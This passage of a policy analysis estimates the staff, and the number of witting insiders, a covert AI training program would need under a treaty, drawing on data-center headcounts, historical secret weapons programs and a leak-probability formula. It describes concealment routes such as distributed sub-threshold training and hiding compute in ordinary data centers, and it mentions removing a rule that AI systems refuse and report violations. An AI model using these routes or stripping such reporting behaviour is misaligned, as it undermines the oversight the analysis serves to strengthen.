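| Logistics | Receiving the first chips and servers | Staff who order and store spare parts |
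| Security | Guarding the construction site | Guards day and night |

Installing the chips is intense but brief work. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene's first building in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully operational by late September. At 72 chips per rack, 50,000 chips fill about 700 racks, so crews had to install roughly eight racks a day for three months. An owner who upgrades to a newer generation of chips has to repeat much of this work.

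The chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). These companies supply the whole industry, so it makes little sense to include their employees in one project's headcount. The suppliers matter to a hidden program that has to buy new chips, because an agreement could require them to track every chip they make. A program that already had its chips could avoid these suppliers.

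### Staff per megawatt and per chip

Forecasts of permanent staff at the Abilene site range from 57 to 1,000. Lancium, the principal developer, agreed to create at least 57 permanent jobs in return for a limit on the site's taxable property value, Quartz reported. Crusoe promised local officials 357 full-time jobs, according to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of a Bloomberg report. Oracle expects 1,000 long-term jobs, according to *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026).

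Companies have reason to state a lower headcount in a contract than in their publicity. They may also be counting different employees. Crusoe planned to hire turbine operators and maintenance staff as well as technicians, while Oracle advertised at least 35 technician openings, Data Center Dynamics reported. So some of Crusoe's 357 may be in addition to Oracle's 1,000.

With 824 MW and 400,000 chips, the ratios are

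staff per 100 MW = staff ÷ 8.24

staff per 10,000 chips = staff ÷ 40

| Abilene figure | People | Per 100 MW | Per 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction workers, highest figure | 9,000 | 1,092 | 225 |
| Permanent jobs, contractual minimum | 57 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Permanent jobs, Crusoe's promise | 357 | 43 | 9 |
| Permanent jobs, Oracle's forecast | 1,000 | 121 | 25 |

The ratios also depend on which megawatt figure is used. Crusoe (2025) puts the campus's total capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, which covers more than the computing equipment. Dividing by that figure would lower Oracle's ratio from 121 to 83.

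Oracle expects more than 1,600 permanent jobs at a site 20 km away in Shackelford County, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 1,400 MW. The ratio is similar, at about 114 jobs per 100 MW, but this may show only that Oracle uses the same staffing assumption everywhere. Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections* reports that the builders in New Mexico had predicted up to 750 permanent jobs until Oracle raised the figure to 1,500. Oracle said that AI data centers need much larger teams for their electrical, mechanical, server and network equipment. Microsoft employed only 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to a 2024 company report cited by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

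xAI's data centers for its Grok models in Memphis, Tennessee, would have a higher ratio. The company, now part of SpaceX, said it employed almost 3,000 people in the city, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates of 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 chips for the campus. Together, these figures give 233 people per 100 MW and 45 per 10,000 chips, almost twice Oracle's forecast for Abilene.

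However, xAI didn't say what its 3,000 employees do, and some may be building new halls or working on Grok. The critical newsletter Oligarch Watch had looked for publicly identifiable employees and job openings in *Imported talent, local pollution*, and concluded that the company was far behind even an earlier promise of up to 500 jobs. That method would miss many technicians and guards, who often have no public profile, but it seems unlikely to miss thousands. Some workers also come only briefly. In October 2026 SpaceX was offering employees extra pay for six-week assignments at two computing sites, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

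A reasonable range for a large site is therefore about 40 to 120 permanent staff per 100 MW, or roughly 10 to 25 per 10,000 chips. The low end comes from Crusoe's promise and the high end from Oracle's forecast. Abilene's last two buildings probably opened only in November 2026, so its settled workforce could fall outside this range.

### Using a site that already exists

A developer that rents chips doesn't need construction workers. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips in the Memphis data centers, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. At Abilene's ratios of staff to chips, running that many takes about 290 to 810 people, and Anthropic doesn't have to employ any of them.

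Converting an old building falls between renting and building a new one. xAI put its first Memphis cluster in a former Electrolux factory (Michigan Public, 2024) and built the cluster in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). Abilene's first building took about 16 months from when the land was cleared. Using an existing building avoids the work on foundations, walls and roof, but if electrical work takes 45% to 70% of the budget, much of the skilled labor is still needed.

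Most rebuilds need only a small part of such a site. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 chips, about 4% of what one Abilene building holds. At 10 to 25 staff per 10,000 chips, that training run would account for two to five data center staff.

Two people couldn't run a separate building, though. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave. A building with one technician, one facilities engineer and one guard always on duty would need about 15 people, whether it held 2,000 chips or 10,000. A program with its own small site could leave faults until morning and avoid most of the night shifts, but it would lose training time.

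A state could hide a program in part of an ordinary data center, whose staff already have a reason to be on site. It would not need to hire any electricians, but it would have to accept the presence of the hundreds of people who already work there, even if few of them ever learned what the chips were doing.

### Training across thousands of small sites

Splitting the chips among several sites increases the number of staff needed. Koopmanschap and Barten treat roughly 10 MW as the size below which satellites may miss a data center. That is enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Ten 10 MW sites with 15 people each would need 150 staff, compared with 40 to 120 for a single 100 MW site.

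The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined a much more extreme version in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cheating state could try to stay under that limit by splitting its chips among many small clusters, or nodes. Each node would process a different part of the training data and share its results with the others over the internet.

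MIRI simulated such networks and then tightened the proposed rule so that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to be registered. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many nodes. The network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it.

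Travel makes a distributed network labor-intensive to set up and maintain. Suppose a network has 20,000 nodes, and each needs one setup visit and four maintenance visits in its first year, for a total of 100,000 visits. A technician who makes two visits a day for 220 working days completes 440, so the network needs about 227 technicians. If all the machines were in one building and a technician could do ten jobs a day, about 45 would be enough.

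These visit rates are invented, but better planning wouldn't remove the problem. Dividing the nodes equally among 227 technicians would give each about 88 addresses. Halving the number of technicians would slow repairs and double the number of addresses each could reveal. The nodes also need rooms, electricity and internet connections, so landlords and other local people would know the equipment existed.

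MIRI concludes that it would be impossible to rule out a technician reporting the network. That seems right for a network of this size, although a technician might mistake a node for ordinary rented computing and have no reason to report it.

### The people who write and grade training data

Data workers label examples, rate a model's answers, correct its mistakes, and write problems in subjects they know well. Developers hire many of them through outside companies. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), an investigation of how these companies recruit, describes three large platforms: Scale AI's Outlier, Surge AI's DataAnnotation, and Mindrift. Outlier claimed more than 100,000 workers. Mindrift announced in July 2025 that 10,000 people had joined its online community.

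Those totals are a very poor guide to the labor behind a frontier model. Many Mindrift members waited weeks or months without a task, and the company says contributors typically work only a few hours a week. It keeps a large pool so it can respond quickly when a customer asks for, say, 50 cybersecurity experts. If a tenth of the 10,000 worked five hours in a given week, they would supply 125 FTEs, shared among all of Mindrift's customers, whatever kinds of models they were building.

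Recruitment figures overstate the workforce even more. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan data worker, recalled a company that required more than 100 trainers to each put 100 recruits through a course every week, of whom often only about ten stayed. Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 jobs in four months of 2025 under only 238 titles, so many of the advertisements repeated the same job in different places. Experts told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the companies recruit this heavily partly to impress investors and large customers.

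Customers' requests are a better basis for an estimate than the size of the pool. A developer that wanted 50 experts in each of ten subjects would hire 500 people, several times as many as the team training the model. If each expert worked five hours a week, their work would add up to only about 63 FTEs.

Software has taken over some of this labor. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check answers, so it can grade millions of attempts during reinforcement learning without human raters. Models can also write training examples. DatologyAI generated far more text for Trinity Large than any group of contractors could have typed, and distillation can replace examples that experts would otherwise write.

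Automatic grading works less well when there is no single correct answer, and Microsoft AI still used human judges in 2026. People also have to write new problems hard enough to be useful. Joan Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 data companies since 2017, said the tasks had become more complex. Antonio Casilli, a professor who has studied data work for over a decade, doubts that the industry has shifted toward experts. He says the platforms were hiring people with doctorates long before, often for very simple labeling.

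Automation has probably reduced the need for human graders the most and for expert writers the least, which would help a rebuild more than a first build. A rebuilding team might need no outside data workers, because it can use published datasets and answers from existing models, and its own members can judge the rest. A team trying to exceed every existing model has no stronger model to copy from and may still need hundreds of specialists.

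A company can keep using data after the people who made it have left. If it paid 500 experts to produce data for an ordinary product in 2025, it could train a secret model on that data in 2027 without contacting any of them. Workers on new data projects may not be told who the customer is either. Mindrift advertised one project to its members only as "Elephant", and they showed interest by posting elephant emojis.

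## How many people in a hidden program would have to know

Like the data workers on "Elephant", an electrician, a guard or a supplier's shipping clerk could work for a hidden program without knowing it, so fewer people would have to know about the program than work for it. Some would still have to know, because somebody has to train the model, decide to hide it and deal with inspectors.

### Which employees would have information

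*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the kinds of employees who would have information about a violation. Its longest list is for large-scale computing that a state hasn't declared, and covers AI researchers and engineers, officials, people who circumvent verification, data center construction and operations staff, suppliers, cluster designers and administrators. The list for violations on a cluster that inspectors already know about leaves out builders, suppliers and administrators but keeps the people who oversee or manage the cluster.

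A person can have information without knowing that something is wrong, and the paper doesn't divide the groups by how much they would know. The table below is a rough attempt to do so.

| Group | What they would know | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who order or coordinate the program | Must know the purpose and the concealment | They decided on both |
| Researchers and engineers who train the model | Must know the purpose | They see the model's size and test its abilities |
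| People who mislead inspectors | Must know about the concealment | They may not know what the chips are for |
| Cluster designers | Could infer the purpose | Few other jobs need thousands of AI chips on one fast network |
| Data center technicians | Could infer the purpose | They handle the chips but don't see the programs |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Senior staff could infer it; clerks need know neither | Very large payments need an explanation |
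| Suppliers | Need know neither | They sell the same equipment to ordinary data centers |
| Construction workers and guards | Need know neither | Their work is much the same at any data center |

Researchers are the hardest group to keep uninformed. Those who choose the mixture of data for a training run will learn which model it is for, although someone who prepares a batch of medical text might not.

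People can expose a hidden program without knowing its purpose or that it is hidden. If inspectors let employees check their employer's declarations, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes, a technician who had replaced chips in a building declared empty would notice the error, even if he had never wondered what the chips were for. The number of people who could reveal something by telling the truth is therefore much larger than the number who know the secret and would have to lie.

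The paper suggests that employees visit a building that the inspectors control, so that their employer can't listen in or single out the ones who talk. This check works only if inspectors talk to the right people, and a state might leave some employees off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether people have the knowledge their jobs require, and ask whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Published headcounts would help with that last question if the inspectors know what each one counts.

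The paper takes its headcounts from contributor lists, with 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. It cites them to show that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people who might talk. They are a poor guide to how many people would have to know about a hidden program, because it wouldn't need a team for the Gemini app but would need officials to run the deception.

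### Compartmentation in AI companies

Compartmentalizing the work could reduce the number of people who have to know, but only where they can do their jobs without seeing one another's results. Interconnects recommends separating teams only where they don't have to design things together. By that standard, a team that collects data or writes evaluations can work somewhat separately from the people who train the model. Work on the architecture, the data mixture and the training software is much harder to separate, since a change to one often requires a change to another.

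Lambert also says that training teams need "extreme isolation" from their company's other goals, so that everyone can concentrate on one model. Separating a whole team from the rest of a company may therefore do little harm to its work, and could even help, but barriers inside the team do much more harm.

Nobody has measured how much those barriers slow a frontier project. Suppose each experiment takes three days and depends on the previous result. If a security rule makes the next group wait a day to see each result, the team will complete 25% fewer experiments in the same time. Mistakes might set the project back more than the delay. The engineers on GPT-4.5 traced several seemingly unrelated problems to one bug, which would have been harder if each engineer had known about only one of the problems.

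OpenAI restricted access to o1, a commercial model, while developing it under the codename Strawberry. Staff could discuss the model only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. SiliconANGLE (2025), summarizing a Financial Times report, calls the practice "tenting". At first people had access to either everything or nothing, which slowed work between teams. OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed.

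Several unnamed people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times about these rules, so the rules did not prevent every leak. But these people described how the company worked, which is less valuable to a rival than o1's training methods. The rules may well have protected what mattered most to OpenAI.

A hidden program would have to conceal its existence as well as its methods. OpenAI planned to sell o1, so it had no need to hide that it was developing new models. Employees without access could still know that a restricted project existed. Under a treaty, that knowledge might be enough for an inspector to start asking questions.

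*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes much weaker secrecy at American AI companies. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including company researchers and executives and former intelligence staff. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading companies, and that Silicon Valley gossip was a "surprisingly reliable" guide to what was coming next in frontier AI. Their report argues for a far more secure national project, and it quotes its insiders anonymously, so the claim about China is hard to check. The claim about gossip is more modest and fits what the Financial Times learned.

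AI companies kept a different secret for longer in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, dates these conversations to the summer and reports that the secret lasted for months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked the companies to pause the work. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted a small team to do any further research in close coordination with it.

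Weeks after that request, rumors spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. They were false, but about the right company and subject. In early December, The New York Times reported the request, citing people familiar with it.

This episode shows that staff at three competing companies and at least two government bodies could keep a technical result quiet for several months. They had an unusually good reason to, since publishing a weakness in encryption could help criminals use it. People in a hidden AI program might instead think the public would be safer if they talked. The number of people who knew about the findings isn't public, so the episode can't show how the risk of a leak grows with headcount.

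The NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Clearances would let the government decide who joins such a project, but they would exclude some of the best researchers. A hidden AI program would face the same problem.

### Three rough counts

No published study counts the staff who knowingly work on a hidden AI program. The totals below are rough estimates that combine the earlier headcounts with assumptions about who would know. They are useful mainly for comparing kinds of programs.

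Suppose a state builds a 100 MW data center and tries to train a model more capable than any before it. This probably takes at least dozens of researchers and engineers, and contributor lists suggest up to about 150, so the range here is 50 to 150. The high total assumes all 150 know about the program. At most 27 of the 137 people who made GPT-4, or about a fifth, worked only on data. If a fifth of the 50 never learned what their data was for, 40 would know about the program.

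At Abilene's ratios, the site would have 40 to 120 permanent staff and about 1,100 construction workers at the peak. The low total includes 4 permanent staff, assuming a tenth of 40 know what the chips are for, and the high total includes 60, assuming half of 120 do. No construction worker needs to know, but the high total includes 1% of them (about 11), such as senior managers. The numbers for officials, administrators and people who mislead inspectors are guesses.

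**A first build inside a declared company.** The same researchers might work at a company where inspectors already monitor the staff and chips. This program needs no construction workers and fewer new administrators, but it still needs people to give inspectors false information about the company's work. Some of the staff who manage the shared cluster would probably notice that it wasn't being used as declared.

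The earlier estimate for a rebuild by a small team with AI agents was 7 to 13 people, all of whom would know what they were training. If they used about as many chips as Arcee did, their training run would account for two to five data center staff. The low total assumes none of these staff know the purpose, and the high total assumes five do.

| Witting staff | First build, own site | First build, declared company | Rebuild with agents |
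|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 40–150 | 40–150 | 7–13 |
| Officials, managers and administrators | 10–50 | 5–30 | 2–10 |
| People who mislead inspectors | 5–20 | 5–20 | 0–5 |
| Data center staff | 4–60 | 2–20 | 0–5 |
| Construction workers | 0–11 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **59–291** | **52–220** | **9–33** |

Researchers and engineers make up more than half of the witting staff in both first builds. The new data center adds over 1,000 people to the headcount but at most 71 to the witting staff, so using an existing company lowers the witting totals only modestly.

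The two first builds differ more in who else would have some information. At a separate site, these people would mostly be builders and technicians, who know little about AI. Inside a company the size of Anthropic, they would include thousands of colleagues who understand how models are trained and might wonder why a team had stopped discussing its work.

The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many technicians would guess the purpose or how many officials would take part. If all 120 permanent staff at the separate site worked out what the chips were doing, the high total would rise from 291 to 351. In a program with 150 researchers, turnover at DeepSeek's rate of about 5% a year would add 15 people over two years.

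The rebuild has far fewer people who know about the program, partly because agents write the training code and monitor the experiments, which people can't do without knowing. Agents can't lay cable or guard a building, but the people who do those jobs don't need to know, so automation may reduce the number who know faster than it reduces the total headcount. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that some people will remain even if AI does all the engineering, including leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centers. Of these, only the leaders would have to know about the program.

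The same paper raises the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would have to know why. The rule would also be hard to apply to open-weight models that people downloaded before an agreement.

### A small and well-known pool

A verifier can also track these people instead of waiting for one of them to talk. Scher and colleagues argue that leading AI researchers are few enough for governments to keep track of a large share of them. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development.

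The 5,000 figure is based on contributor lists. Scher and colleagues added up the names listed for GPT-5 (470), Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Llama 3 (559), DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168), for a total of 2,708. They then raised the total to account for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish comparable lists. The estimate has the usual weaknesses of contributor lists.

The figure is also from 2025 and is probably too low for late 2026. Anthropic alone now has about 3,000 employees in technical jobs, although many of them build products. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, from June 2026, gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of how many researchers matter to frontier development.

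The evidence for a critical group in the hundreds is thinner. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who led an AI research lab at Amazon and guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to spend a huge computing budget on building such a model. That is one executive's opinion, and a government with no better choice might trust someone else. Still, his guess fits Lambert's view that the core modeling teams stay small.

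The draft treaty would let inspectors keep track of these researchers by interviewing them, monitoring where they work, and placing permanent auditors in high-risk organizations. A partial precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The center helped scientists find work, which gave them a reason to stay visible.

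A small pool makes absences easier to notice. If 50 people left a critical group of 500 for a hidden first build, one in ten would be missing. Their former colleagues would probably know most of them by name and could say who had stopped publishing, given a vague answer about a new job or moved without explanation. The same 50 would be 1% of 5,000 technical staff, and fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

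Even a small team could attract attention in this way. At DeepSeek's rate of departures, about 25 people in a group of 500 would leave their jobs in an ordinary year. If ten more left to join a hidden program, the total might not look unusual, but an inspector could check what all 35 were doing. Checking the 250 or so who would leave a group of 5,000 would take more work but still seems feasible.

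The months after an agreement would be much harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* speculates that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If employment fell in proportion, at least 4,500 of 5,000 people would change jobs or duties, nearly all of them for innocent reasons. Inspectors could learn little from unexplained absences until they had established where these people went.

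Employment records also wouldn't reveal a program inside a declared company, because its researchers could keep the same employer and desk. Interviews and resident auditors would be more useful there. The paper also suggests having several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way, but says this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

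Some of the specialists needed to defeat verification belong to even smaller groups. If states put monitoring devices in or around AI chips, a violator might need hardware security experts to get past them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites one academic's estimate of 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States, including graduate students, and another's of at least 200 in Europe. Inspectors might be able to give most of the leading researchers a chance to report attempts to recruit them. Better technical monitoring could therefore increase the number of people who would have to know about a hidden program, and these specialists often know one another.

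The main objection to tracking known researchers is that a state can train new ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that many people can gain AI expertise, and Scher and colleagues think that millions, perhaps tens of millions, already have basic technical knowledge. A talented physicist who had never worked for an AI company wouldn't be on a list of frontier researchers, and nobody in the field would notice her absence.

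This objection is much stronger for a rebuild than for a first build. Newcomers can learn published methods, use open software and ask agents for help. Before Trinity Large, Arcee's team had never pretrained a model on that scale, although its members weren't beginners. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes the skills needed to advance the frontier as rare, and people acquire some of them only by working on large training runs. Newcomers attempting a first build would probably need either experienced teachers, whom inspectors would be watching, or several years and many failed runs.

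Some research would escape this kind of tracking even if it involved no newcomers. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice most large efforts, but warn that work on a completely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that once AI systems can do the research, a hidden program would need only computing power. Watching researchers would then reveal very little, and inspectors would have to rely on finding the chips and the people who run them.

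## How often large secret programs have leaked or been detected

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had about 129,000 workers at its peak in June 1944. Most were building or running factories and didn't know what the factories were for. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. If so, less than 1% of the workforce knew the work involved atoms.

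A program's secrecy can fail if the public finds out about it, a rival's intelligence service discovers it, or spies steal its technical details. The Manhattan Project avoided public exposure for three years, until the American government announced the bomb. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a secret city in New Mexico run by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, but it had only guesses about what he was making. The Soviet Union knew about the work by 1942 and obtained many of its technical details before the war ended.

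### Soviet sources inside the Manhattan Project

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, an early clue to their secret work, and wrote to Stalin about it. Soviet intelligence already had reports from sources in Britain. Inspectors who tracked leading AI researchers would look for a similar halt in publishing.

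*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying and its lessons for AI, describes what the spies passed on. The two most important spies were physicists. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain, later joined the American project. Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to help on his own initiative.

Two spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and having two sources made Soviet leaders more confident that it wasn't disinformation. The Soviets copied the design for their first nuclear test in 1949. Other sources supplied part of a bomb's triggering mechanism, a tiny sample of enriched uranium, and plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. In all, the spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

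Compartmentation kept tens of thousands of the Manhattan Project's factory workers uninformed, but not physicists like Fuchs and Hall, who needed to understand the bomb to do their jobs. The project also couldn't be very selective about whom it hired, because it needed the best scientists it could find during a war. Several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and the project's leaders worried more about congressional oversight than espionage.

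Most of the spies acted out of ideology. Hall thought it was dangerous for only one country to have the bomb. A researcher in a hidden AI program might reason similarly, or might believe that the treaty was right. The study also suggests nationalism, money and a belief in open-source software as possible motives for AI spies.

American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, after decrypting Soviet cables. By then he was working at a British nuclear laboratory. The managers of a hidden AI program might likewise believe for years that their secret was safe while a foreign government read their reports.

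The stolen designs probably saved the Soviet Union some time, although the study concludes that the Soviets could have built a bomb within a few years without them. The study also argues that some of what AI researchers know, such as a sense of which ideas are worth trying, is very hard to steal. A treaty inspector wouldn't need that knowledge and would only have to learn where the project is located.

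### Biopreparat and Iraq's nuclear program

The Soviet Union kept a very large program secret for longer. Biopreparat, founded in 1973, developed biological weapons under the cover of civilian medical research, although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them. Ken Alibek, its former second-in-command, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program, especially after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The first detailed account from a senior insider came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then raised the matter privately with Moscow. Russia didn't publicly admit to the program until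 1992.

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program during the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared nuclear sites. A common estimate of its staff is about 7,000, though estimates vary with how many support workers they include. The inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi engineer who had defected helped reveal an effort to enrich uranium with large magnets.

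| Program | People | Discovery by a rival or inspectors | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 129,000 at its peak | Soviet intelligence, by 1942 | American announcement, August 1945 |
| Biopreparat | More than 30,000, according to Alibek | Detailed account from a defector, 1989 | Russian admission, 1992 |
| Iraq's nuclear program | About 7,000 | Defector and inspectors, 1991 | 1991 |

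These programs lasted three to 19 years without full public exposure, though they had far more staff than a hidden AI program would probably need. In each case, people with inside knowledge gave a foreign government important information about the program. Iraq is the weakest evidence for detection through insiders, because the inspectors would have had much less access if Iraq had not lost a war.

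Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built secret nuclear facilities without inspectors noticing. All were under standard inspection agreements, which concentrated on declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later investigated hidden facilities in four states. Three of those investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and none began mainly because of the IAEA's own routine procedures.

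These cases can't give a reliable success rate for secret programs, because nobody can count the programs that stayed secret. Baker thinks there are probably few undiscovered nuclear programs. States usually want rivals to know that they have a nuclear deterrent, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. Both reasons may apply less to AI. A model that breaks codes, for example, may be most useful while nobody else knows it exists.

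South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and announced this only in 1993. Other governments had suspected the program since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. They learned more from the site than from the program's staff.

### Grimes's formula for the chance of a leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings. For a group whose size stays constant, his formula is

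L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the chance that someone has exposed the secret after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people exposes it in a given year.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one became public, which gives a minimum value for p:

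p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Minimum leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^−6 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^−6 |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^−4 |

The PRISM rate is about four leaks a year for every million people who know a secret. Grimes used it in his main calculations to be as generous as possible to conspirators. The FBI rate is about 60 times higher.

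The next table applies both rates to staff numbers for GPT-4, Gemini and the Manhattan Project, assuming everyone knows the secret for five years.

| People | Where the number comes from | Chance of exposure, PRISM rate | Chance of exposure, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Estimated FTEs for GPT-4 | 0.12% | 6.7% |
| 284 | Names credited for GPT-4 | 0.58% | 29% |
| 941 | Names credited for the first Gemini models | 1.9% | 64% |
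| 129,000 | Manhattan Project at its peak | 87% | 99% |

The first row applies only if all 57 people work full-time.

For small groups, the chance of exposure rises almost in proportion to the number of people who know a secret. At the PRISM rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

The formula gives odd results for very large groups. Its yearly term can't exceed one, so the chance of exposure after a year never passes 63%, even if a billion people know. Multiplying together everyone's chances of staying silent for five years, then subtracting the result from one, gives the Manhattan Project a 93% chance of exposure, compared with the formula's 87%. The two methods give almost identical results for a few hundred people.

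The 2016 paper also had a more serious problem with groups that shrink. In one example, where 5,000 conspirators gradually die off, the calculated chance that the secret has come out reaches 38% after 29 years and then falls, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, avoids this by adding up the risk over time. For a group of constant size, both methods give the same result.

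### Why the leak rate could be much too low

Grimes calculated the PRISM rate as if all 30,000 NSA employees knew about the program, but acknowledges that the real number was probably much smaller. If only 1,000 knew, the rate would be 30 times higher. The Tuskegee figure has a similar weakness because it is based on the modern staff of the entire US Public Health Service.

The Manhattan Project's estimated chance of exposure depends heavily on how many workers are counted. Over three years, the PRISM rate gives a 71% chance if all 129,000 are counted, but only 1.2% if 1,000 are. The project stayed secret from the public, which fits the lower figure better, but a single case can't settle the question.

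The leak rate is much higher if spies are counted. A thousand people keeping a secret for three years add up to 3,000 person-years, so Fuchs and Hall alone would make one leak for every 1,500 person-years, about 160 times the PRISM rate. This estimate is crude, because neither man was there for all three years and there were other spies. But it suggests that a rate 100 times PRISM's is plausible when a foreign intelligence service is willing to receive the secrets.

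For the 284 people credited on GPT-4, that rate would be 4.09 × 10^−4 a year, and the calculation would be

- chance of a leak in one year: 1 − (1 − 0.000409)^284 ≈ 0.11
- chance of exposure in five years: 1 − e^(−5 × 0.11) ≈ 42%

The original rate gave 0.58%. The two numbers would lead a state considering a hidden program to opposite conclusions about its risk of exposure, and the formula can't be used to determine which number is right.

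Selection could push the estimate in the other direction, because all three scandals became public and the sample leaves out groups that never leaked. Grimes accepts that this could make his rates too high, but thinks his generous staff numbers more than offset this. With only three cases, there is no good way to check whether they do.

The formula also gives everyone the same chance of leaking. A senior researcher could reveal almost everything about the model, far more than a guard who has never heard of it. Managers can choose loyal people and watch them closely. Colleagues can influence one another, so that one resignation leads to several more. Grimes notes that the leak rate probably varies widely with how committed people are to the secret.

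Speaking up doesn't always expose a secret. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the laboratory's methods between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. If a treaty gave people like Whitehurst an outside office to write to, more complaints could lead to discoveries. Company payrolls leave out contractors such as Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM.

The formula covers only leaks from the people involved. It leaves out satellite images, intercepted messages, suspicious purchases and other evidence that an intelligence agency might use. If the leak rate is right, the result is therefore closer to a minimum chance of detection for a hidden AI program.

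### How an AI agreement could encourage people to talk

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes eight measures aimed at covert projects, in rough order of priority, starting with whistleblowers. It suggests extending asylum to a whistleblower's family and offering financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so an AI agreement would probably need a separate fund for rewards.

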